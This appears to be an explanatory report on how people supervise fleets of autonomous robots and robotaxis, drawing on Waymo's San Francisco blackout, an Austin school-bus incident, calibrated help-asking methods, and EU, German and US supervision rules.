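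Even if the 12 supervisors cut each answer to 15 seconds, they would still have enough work for 14 people.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state.

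Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing. This caused no notable trouble for the first five hours. Waymo began returning some cars to its depot at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power.

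At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Even if each stop was at a different dark signal, the cars made over 5,400 crossings without such a stop. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or emergency workers had to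 retrieve it.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but this number almost certainly refers to stops. That many cars can't have stalled if only 829 were in the area, so each car averaged nearly two stops. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they did, since a car that waits for three minutes at an empty junction is only a nuisance. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave only the two-minute threshold. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

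Waymo's explanation is that the outage produced a concentrated spike in requests. The day's total would hardly have been enough to overwhelm the operators. If 70 people were on duty, as in February, and each answer took 45 seconds, they could have handled 5,600 requests an hour, and the cars crossed only 7,000 or so dark signals all day, many without asking. Either the requests came in a very short burst, or few of the people on duty could take them, or each took far longer than usual. Congestion probably made things worse, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, including other Waymo cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had relative to its operating fleet, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

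Calls also backed up on the hotline Waymo runs for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that day, and that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The delays were especially troubling because the people best placed to know which cars were doing harm could not quickly reach the company that could move them.

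On 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets in declining to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company disclosed both in its filing but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

### More staff, fewer requests or fewer cars

Waymo now sends its cars information about regional outages. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about these lights suddenly increase. Waymo has also introduced a triage system, given its hotline dispatchers more training, and promised a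 line of communication that stays open during large events. It would not tell the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond.

If the company with 12 supervisors relied on hiring instead of these measures, it would need about 60 on duty to keep the average wait under ten seconds during the surge. Staffing the 48 extra desks around the clock would take another 200 employees, who would have work on only a few days a year.

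On-call staff are cheaper. The company could train 48 people who normally do other jobs and call them in when needed. But the queue in the example reaches 200 robots within ten minutes, so the staff would have to log in almost at once, or the company would have to call them before the surge. In San Francisco there was time to do that, because the first lights went dark about five hours before the requests piled up. A feed from the electricity company would have given more warning than an alert based on the requests, which goes off only when the surge has begun.

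Priority rules determine which robots wait, but they don't add capacity. Suppose a tenth of the 3,350 requests come from robots that are blocking a junction, a tram line or an ambulance. If supervisors always answer these first, each waits only about 9 seconds on average, even with all 12 supervisors permanently busy. The other robots wait longer than they would without the rule. This is worthwhile if they are parked out of the way, which is usually clear from their position on the map. A priority rule for robots doesn't help a fire officer on hold, so emergency callers need their own staff, whom the operating company does not reassign to the robots' queue when it gets long.

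The same logic suggests reserving some supervisors for the rest of the fleet. The 700 unaffected robots make 350 requests an hour, which is 5.8 supervisors' worth of work, so two people could not handle them. Reserving seven would keep those robots moving but leave five for the 300 in trouble. Whether that is the right split depends on where a stopped robot does more harm.

Removing the need for requests is the most effective measure in the example. If the 300 robots no longer send requests about dark traffic lights and return to their normal rate, the load falls back to 8.3 and the original 12 supervisors are enough. A single decision that the district has no power replaces thousands of separate ones. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

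The drawback is that nobody checks each crossing any more. If the confirmations ever caught mistakes, such as a car taking a working red light for a dark one, that protection is missing when the streets are most chaotic, and the software may repeat a mistake at every junction. Waymo could check whether they did by counting how often its remote assistants told a car not to proceed, but it has published no such figure. A rule that takes one minute of a supervisor's time on an ordinary day can require hundreds of minutes of staff time at once when many robots trigger it together.

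It also protects only against the emergency the engineers planned for. Cars designed to handle power cuts may still all request help in a flood, in thick smoke or after an earthquake. If the mobile network fails as well, no request reaches anyone, so a larger pool doesn't help.

Pausing the service works against any of these, because it reduces the number of robots that can get into trouble. But the company would have to take nearly nine-tenths of the 300 affected robots off the streets. After handling 350 requests an hour from the rest of the fleet, the 12 supervisors have time for at most 370 more, which is what 37 of the affected robots generate. The company would also have to pause early, since a robot that is already stuck can't drive itself home. Waymo paused its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, when its cars were already standing in junctions.

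Pausing service during an emergency leaves passengers without transport when some of them may need it most, and the cars need somewhere to go. Waymo's depot was short of power, and the company brought cars back in waves.

Some cars will still need a person on site. If each of the 63 retrievals in San Francisco took a crew 45 minutes, including the drive through the jams, ten crews would have needed almost five hours. These crews don't appear in any vehicles-per-supervisor ratio, and unlike remote assistants, they can't be shared between cities. City officials complained that firefighters and police had been doing this work, and Waymo agreed that the industry relied on them too much.

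An operating company's least expensive preparation is probably to decide in advance when to pause. Twelve supervisors who need a minute per answer can clear 720 requests an hour. If requests arrive faster than that for five minutes and nobody can quickly remove the cause, the backlog will keep growing, and someone on duty needs the authority to stop sending out robots without waiting to see whether the queue clears. The company can rehearse this by replaying its request logs with a third of the fleet in difficulty at once. A city that wants to know how a robotaxi service will cope with the next blackout would learn more from that rehearsal than from the number of cars per supervisor.

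## Deciding when the robot asks for help and when it stops

Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout show what can happen when robots ask too often. A robot that asks too rarely makes mistakes that a person could have prevented. When no one is watching continuously, safety depends on the robot asking at the right moments, people answering correctly, and the robot waiting somewhere safe for the answer.

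### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the robot makes an error if it decides by itself, and q the chance of an error if it follows a person's answer. Deciding alone has an expected cost of p × the cost of an error. Asking has an expected cost of q × the cost of an error, plus the cost of asking, which includes the supervisor's time and any harm the robot does by standing still. The robot should therefore ask when

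(p − q) × cost of an error > cost of asking.

Suppose an error does 1,000 times as much harm as asking a question. If the robot is wrong 2% of the time and the person 1%, asking prevents on average 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times as much harm as it causes. If the person is also wrong 2% of the time, asking prevents no harm on average, and the robot should decide by itself however serious an error would be.

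Average error rates can hide most of the benefit of asking for help. For example, a delivery robot might make 1,000 road crossings and get 20 wrong if it never asked, with an error rate of 0.1% on 900 easy crossings and 19.1% on 100 difficult ones. A person would get 1% of either kind wrong.

| Policy | Questions | Expected errors | Total cost, measured in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 20,000 |
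| Always ask | 1,000 | 10 | 11,000 |
| Ask only about difficult crossings | 100 | 1.9 | 2,000 |

Asking for help on the easy crossings makes the robot less safe, because the person would get about nine wrong and the robot about one. People probably make more errors on difficult crossings, but asking about those would make the robot safer even if people got 15% of them wrong.

The best policy requires the robot to distinguish difficult crossings from easy ones. The software's own confidence is not enough for this, because it can be high even when the software is wrong.

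### Calibrating a robot's confidence

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to correct for unreliable confidence. Their robots got their plans from a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. The method works as follows:

1. The language model receives a written description of the scene, the instruction and some examples. It proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed.
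2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. The probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that action. Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities.
3. Before the robot starts work, people label the right action in 400 sample situations. The software gives each situation a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
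4. The software sorts the scores and chooses a cutoff. For a success rate of 85%, the cutoff is the 341st lowest score (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that score is 0.9, the robot will from then on consider every action in which the model's confidence is at least 0.1.
5. In a new situation, the robot acts if exactly one action qualifies. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and less than 0.1 to everything else. Both bowls qualify, so the robot asks which one the person means. If it always chose the bowl the model rated most likely, it would pick the right one here, but it would also microwave the metal bowl without asking whenever the model rated that one higher.

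The method guarantees that

P(the right action is among those that qualify) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the error rate the designer accepts, 15% in this example. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly off, as long as new situations come from the same mix as the samples. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff than the one above, to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the particular samples they had collected.

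For tasks with several steps, each sample task was scored by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right action, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. If each of ten steps were independently right 85% of the time, all ten would be right only about 20% of the time.

They tested the method on two real robots, one that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and one that handled objects in an office kitchen. The simpler rule in the table adds up the model's uncorrected confidences in possible actions until they reach a chosen total. If that takes more than one action, the robot asks for help.

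| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, calibrated (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, calibrated (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

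Calibration reduced the number of questions the robot asked without making its plans worse. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than its target because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot sometimes chose the right action but failed to carry it out.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the language models date from 2023 and a newer one would presumably need less help. A robot that asks for help with about two-thirds of its tasks would also take up far too much of a supervisor's time in a large fleet. A comparison between models, made without real robots, is more relevant today. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, calibration made the planner ask for help more often, 86% of the time, instead of making more errors, so it still met its target.

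The guarantee is an average over all situations, so a robot can meet it and still fail every time in a rare situation. If one situation in 1,000 involves a school bus, 400 samples have a two-in-three chance of containing no school bus. The method also depends on the description of the scene. If the robot's vision software misses the metal bowl, only one bowl qualifies, so the robot does not ask for help.

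Later researchers have tried to catch failures while the robot is moving. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained a failure detector on the internal signals of models that control robots directly, using both successful and failed attempts. They used conformal prediction to set the detector's alarm threshold.

Calibration also assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the asking rule, this means setting q to zero.

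### Choosing which robot to help first

When two robots ask at once, the supervisor should usually begin with the one for which

cost of each minute of waiting / minutes of help needed

is higher. A robot that blocks a tram line at a cost of $10 a minute and needs two minutes of help scores 5. One that stands by a wall at a cost of $1 a minute and needs 30 seconds scores 2, so it can wait.

Robots that are about to fail may also need attention before they ask for it. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), by Hoque, Chen and colleagues, gives each robot a priority score and sends available people to those with the highest scores. The proposed version bases the score on whether a robot has broken a constraint, how uncertain its software is about the next action, and how likely it is to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, this version achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as other ways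 of assigning people. The robots also learned from each correction, so good assignments reduced the need for later help.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve real robots during training. One walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. The other stays at a virtual-reality station and takes control of whichever robot the system connects to it.

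A prediction model also checks the robots' camera images and can call for a takeover by itself. It was trained on each moment when the first person pressed the key, as examples of robots that needed help, and on moments from normal running, as examples of robots that were fine. The model gives only a yes or no for each robot, so it does not rank robots that need help at the same time.

After training, the robots succeeded in 80–95% of attempts at four tasks and got 1.7 to 4.2 times as much done as before. The training worked, but these results don't measure how well the model timed takeovers. A person still watched the robots throughout, and if that person overlooks a kind of failure, the model may learn to treat it as normal. A company that wants to replace the person with such a model should first test it on failures that people have missed.

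### A wrong answer about a school bus

A robot can ask for help at the right moment, wait safely and still do the wrong thing because a person gives it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case (number HWY26FH007).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An oncoming Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

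The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent gave this answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection might have left the agent with an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the stop arms were out before the question and still out after the answer, so a slightly older picture would have shown them too. The agent may have misread the image, looked at the wrong vehicle or answered too quickly. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it measures whether its agents answer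 correctly and how long they take. Pressure for speed can make errors more likely.

Five weeks after the incident, Waymo told Markey in the same letter that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. Zoox wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Austin incident casts doubt on such claims, though they may hold for suggested paths and not for answers to questions. The car can check a suggested path for obstacles, and Waymo points to a video in which a car delays taking one because a cyclist is approaching. But if an agent answers a question about what something is, the car may have no better evidence with which to reject the answer. Checking for obstacles wouldn't have helped in Austin either. The car's lane was clear, but the law required it to wait because a child might step out.

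A car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose that its software puts the chance of active signals at 90% and that agents are wrong 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

That is far too high to drive on. If a second agent, who has not seen the first answer, also says "No", the chance falls to about 0.09%. This calculation assumes the agents' mistakes are independent, which they won't be if a blurred image misleads both. The second question would add little work, and the car needs to ask it only if the first answer contradicts the car's own estimate and would let it do something dangerous. The NTSB has not published the estimate Waymo's software made in Austin.

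A car that rejects advice too readily may stay stuck when the agent is right. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this may have happened during the San Francisco blackout, with the cars rejecting everything the agents suggested.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief said that no collisions had occurred in these events and that the company's cars outperformed human drivers around school buses. He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

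### Where a robot waits

Whether a robot should stop to ask for help depends on where it would wait. Suppose asking does 1 unit of harm when the robot waits against a wall, an error does 1,000 units, and a person is one percentage point less likely than the robot to make that error. Asking then prevents 10 units of harm on average, so the robot should ask. If it would wait in a traffic lane, and the delay and danger to others raise the harm of asking to 20 units, it should not stop there to ask. It could ask earlier or move out of the way first.

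A car at town speed may travel 500 metres or more before it gets an answer, so asking earlier means asking from that far away. The car can do this for a road closure on a map, but not for a puddle or a parked van.

A stopped car can be a minor nuisance or a serious hazard, depending on how quickly someone answers its request for help. In a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, it makes seven or eight of them brake or swerve if it waits 45 seconds, and 300 if it waits half an hour.

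SAE International's definition of the minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to stop in its own lane. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for four years to add a lower limit to that definition. If a vehicle either keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would place it at level 4 of SAE's scale, where the automation handles its own failures. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the automation requests it.

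If a car can't leave a dangerous place without an answer from a remote assistant, the assistant is part of its safety system, whatever the company calls the job. This is a good test of whether a company really has remote assistance.

However, vehicles should not be required to leave the lane in every case. A car with a failed steering motor may be unable to pull over safely. After a collision, moving can be more dangerous than staying put. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

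By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 stopped in the traffic lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. Stopping gave a person time to make sure the car could move without hurting anyone, which its software might not have been able to do reliably.

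Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for such cases, since a careful driver would also stay put after hitting someone. The comparison is harder to test than a fixed rule, because people can disagree about what a careful driver would do. A regulator could at least require companies to report how long their vehicles stay stopped in active lanes and why.

A humanoid robot has to keep its balance even when standing still, and cutting the power in mid-step would make it fall. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when humanoids carry something together, forces pass through the object and can disturb their balance. If two of them are carrying a cupboard and one suddenly stops, the other may fall. To stop safely, each robot must get both feet on the ground and they must put down the load together, so their software needs a stopping procedure for each task.

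### What reviews find and when

Companies review remote assistance to find wrong answers and improve the software and the staff. In their letters to Markey, all seven say they keep records of remote sessions. May Mobility records its agents' screens and turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week and takes staff who lack knowledge off active duty for coaching. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining.

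Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. A random sample of 200 sessions has only an 18% chance of containing at least one such answer, and it takes about 3,000 sessions to raise the chance to 95%. A company that audits 2% of its sessions will miss 98% of the wrong answers. Random audits are still useful because they provide an estimate of q, which the asking rule requires. To find dangerous answers, a company would do better to review every session in which the agent contradicted the software and the car then drove on.

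An outside audit may not measure how often remote assistants give wrong answers. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. According to Waymo's letter, the audit examined training, procedures and whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The letter gives no error rate for the answers.

A review takes time even when it finds the fault. Many of Waymo's school-bus violations had a different cause from the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after an update in late summer 2025 the software could misclassify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to make way.

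Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and all affected cars had the correction by 17 November. In the meantime, police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Eight weeks is fairly quick for repairing a fleet of 3,067 cars, but children were getting on and off buses throughout that time.

While a company fixes a fault in its robots, it can reduce the danger by keeping them out of the situation they handle badly. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children get on and off school buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had done so or planned to. According to CBS News, the district said Waymo had refused.

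Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's repair was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents had occurred after Waymo completed it. Some of the later incidents may have involved wrong answers from agents, which a change to the car's own driving decisions would not prevent.

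Outsiders helped to reveal the problem. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a media report about a car in Atlanta as the reason for the agency's first investigation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations there and that the district passed them to the police. Such cameras are especially useful when the car and its remote assistant make the same mistake, because the company's log then shows a question, an answer and an uneventful drive, which give a reviewer no reason to investigate.

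## What the law requires of human supervisors

Among the main European and American rules on supervising robots, only the US rule for small drones requires someone to watch a machine throughout its operation. It is also the only one that limits how many machines a person may supervise. The others require a person who can step in, or a qualified person whom the robot or the emergency services can reach quickly.

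The table covers the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation (on the safe design of machines), Germany's Road Traffic Act, the US aviation rules for drones under 55 pounds (Part 107), California's rules for driverless vehicles, and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

| Rule and date | Who supervises | What they must be able to do | Limit on numbers | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
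| EU AI Act, Article 14 (for AI in products, from 2 August 2028) | A trained person with authority to act | Understand the system, monitor it, override it and stop it safely | None | No specific rule in Article 14 |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | A person responsible for the machine | Receive information and alerts; stop it, restart it or move it to safety | None | The machine must not operate without its supervisory function |
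| Germany's Road Traffic Act (since July 2021) | A technically qualified person | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the automation, contact passengers | None | The vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition |
| US Part 107 (since 2016) | A certified pilot, who may have an observer | See the drone throughout the flight and control it | One drone per person without a waiver | The pilot must ensure beforehand that a loss of control creates no undue hazard |
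| California (since July 2026, with more from July 2028) | Remote staff, plus technicians on the ground | Answer emergency callers within 30 seconds; immobilise the vehicle or have it moved | None | The company sends a technician to a vehicle that is stuck |
| US weapons directive (2023 version) | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | None | A weapon that can't keep to its limits must end the engagement or get more input |

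### Able to monitor, or made to monitor

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. AI is high-risk if, for example, a product's safety depends on it and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

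These are duties to make monitoring possible, not to monitor all the time. But in some settings, proportionate oversight could well mean having a person watch a screen, for instance if a robot has dangerous failures that its software misses but a person could stop. Under the Act, supervisors should also stay aware of their tendency to rely too heavily on the system.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products, so it applies to most robots.

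Cars and aircraft, including drones, have their own EU safety laws, and Article 14 applies to them only indirectly, when the EU writes new rules under those laws. The negotiators of the Digital Omnibus also discussed treating machinery this way, so a maker of warehouse robots should check the amended text before assuming that Article 14 applies.

### The delivery robot under the Machinery Regulation

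The Machinery Regulation, an EU law, is more specific about mobile robots. It defines the supervisory function of autonomous mobile machinery as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that delivers information and alerts and allows limited orders. Supervision under this definition is therefore not continuous monitoring, and in return the machine must ensure its own essential safety functions without a person's constant involvement.

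A pavement robot that is too slow to need approval as a motor vehicle would normally count as machinery. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example, sold after 20 January 2027, stops short of the parked van and requests help from a supervisor who is busy with another robot.

The request itself fits the regulation well, because the supervisor need not have been watching and may have other robots to look after. But once they turn to this robot, the information they receive must give a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, so a single blurred picture of the van would not be enough.

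The supervisory function may allow a person only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the robot's protective devices are working. Backing the robot up against a wall is clearly allowed. Marking a route to the next ramp is harder to classify, because a route is neither a start nor a move to safety. The operating company could argue that the supervisor is giving the robot a new task, which it then carries out by itself after a normal start. That reading seems reasonable, but a company should ask the body that assesses the machine before building its service on it. Steering the robot past the van with a joystick would be remote driving, and the company would have to justify it under the regulation's rules for remotely controlled machines.

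The robot must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive. If the mobile connection fails while the robot is on the pavement, it can stop and wait, but stopping halfway across a road would be more dangerous than continuing. A sensible design would check the connection before each crossing and let the robot finish a crossing it has started. The manufacturer also has to decide how long a dropout must last before the function counts as inactive, since a robot that stopped at every half-second gap would be impractical.

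The regulation requires the machine to warn its supervisor of dangerous situations that need intervention, but a robot that has mistaken the driveway for a clear path will not send a warning. Rules about the supervisor cannot make up for this, so the arrangement can satisfy the rule on non-permanent supervision only if the robot's own detection is good enough. Tests of the robot must show that it is.

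### Germany's technical supervisor

German law assigns the supervision of driverless vehicles to a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off a vehicle's automation and approve manoeuvres for it. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it has to propose a manoeuvre and supply the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then acts as a human in the loop, approving the manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger traffic.

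The supervisor must also act on the vehicle's signals about its condition, switch off the automation promptly when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. All of these duties begin with a signal, so the job is one of receptivity, as SAE International uses the term. The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per person.

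A regulation accompanying Germany's autonomous driving law requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, for instance in engineering, as well as a driving licence. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition without help. Germany's demanding requirements therefore concern the vehicle and the supervisor's qualifications, not how long the supervisor can keep watching a screen.

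### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then selects targets by itself. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although it is often read that way. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level that fits every weapon.

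Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises and can stop, such as those that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden attack. This arrangement, known as a human on the loop, is allowed because there is too little time to request approval. The same lack of time rules out remote emergency braking in cars.

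The word "appropriate" lets one directive cover everything from a missile interceptor to a slow patrol drone. But the word sets no standard that an outsider could measure, so whether a given weapon complies depends mostly on how strict its reviewers are.

### One pilot, one small drone

Part 107 requires the remote pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, to keep the drone in sight for the whole flight, with no aid other than glasses or contact lenses, and to watch the surrounding airspace. One person may not fly or observe more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules if the applicant shows that the operation would be safe, but it does not waive the line-of-sight rule for paid deliveries, so delivery companies need separate approvals.

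Requiring someone to watch makes more sense for a drone than for a delivery robot, because flights are short and a drone that strays towards a helicopter may not detect it. But the limit of one drone per supervisor would stop a delivery service from spreading each supervisor's wages over several machines.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 is meant to make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. It would make the operating company responsible, and the company would appoint an operations supervisor for the whole service and flight coordinators to oversee flights. The proposal would drop the fixed limit on how many drones one person can oversee, so a coordinator could oversee more than one.

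As of 3 December 2026, the rule was not final. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which had been under White House review since 10 July. A transport department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said that the delay was partly due to a wish to avoid tying the rule to today's technology, and that the final version would be very close to the published proposal. The main dispute has been over which aircraft should give way, rather than supervision. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments concerned right of way. Until the final rule takes effect, one pilot per small drone remains the default.

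### A federal letter and a California law

On 8 July 2026 the head of the US road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency head called these failures a "functional insufficiency", said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases, and announced meetings with developers by the end of the month.

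It created no duty to employ or train supervisors. NHTSA treated the problem as a fault in the vehicles, which should recognise a fire engine without human help. The agency is also developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies running driverless vehicles to "continuously monitor the status of each autonomous vehicle on a public road". The duty falls on the company and covers the vehicle's status, which software can track, so the rule doesn't require a person to watch continuously. A person has to answer the emergency services' phone line within 30 seconds, and also calls from a two-way voice device on the vehicle. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice-device rule. The person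 who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs. If officials send a message to keep vehicles out of an emergency area, the company has two minutes to redirect its fleet.

The person on the phone must also have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads. Nobody can follow hundreds of cars the way a driver follows traffic, so the most the law can sensibly require is probably a map of the fleet that lets the person quickly open any car's cameras.

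SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from 1 July 2028. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have:

- enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in its own plans
- enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support
- technicians whom it sends at once when a vehicle is stuck, blocks traffic or needs help on site, or when the emergency services request one.

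If a shared fault or outage disables many vehicles, the company must tell local authorities where they are. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but neither requirement applies to a remote assistant. According to the law's opening findings, people who give vehicles remote input must also be in the country, to keep signal delays short, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines could therefore apparently keep working from there. This distinction fits the risk, since signal delay matters far more when steering a vehicle than when advising it.

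The staffing duty has two weaknesses. The company itself estimates how many simultaneous sessions to plan for, so if it plans only for ordinary evenings, it will conclude that it has enough capacity. The duty to respond immediately also does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off a vehicle. This exception is fair, since a company can't answer a request it never receives, but it covers the kind of emergency that strands a whole fleet.

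Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send technicians or report a fleet-wide failure. The penalty can reach $10,000 if a vehicle obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These penalties do not cover the remote staffing duty, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces through the company's permit. The DMV cannot renew or expand the permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

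Companies must report technicians' response times and handling of emergencies every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries. An earlier version would also have required monthly figures on how often remote staff took control of vehicles. That requirement was removed, so companies can keep these figures secret, as all seven did when Senator Markey asked for them.

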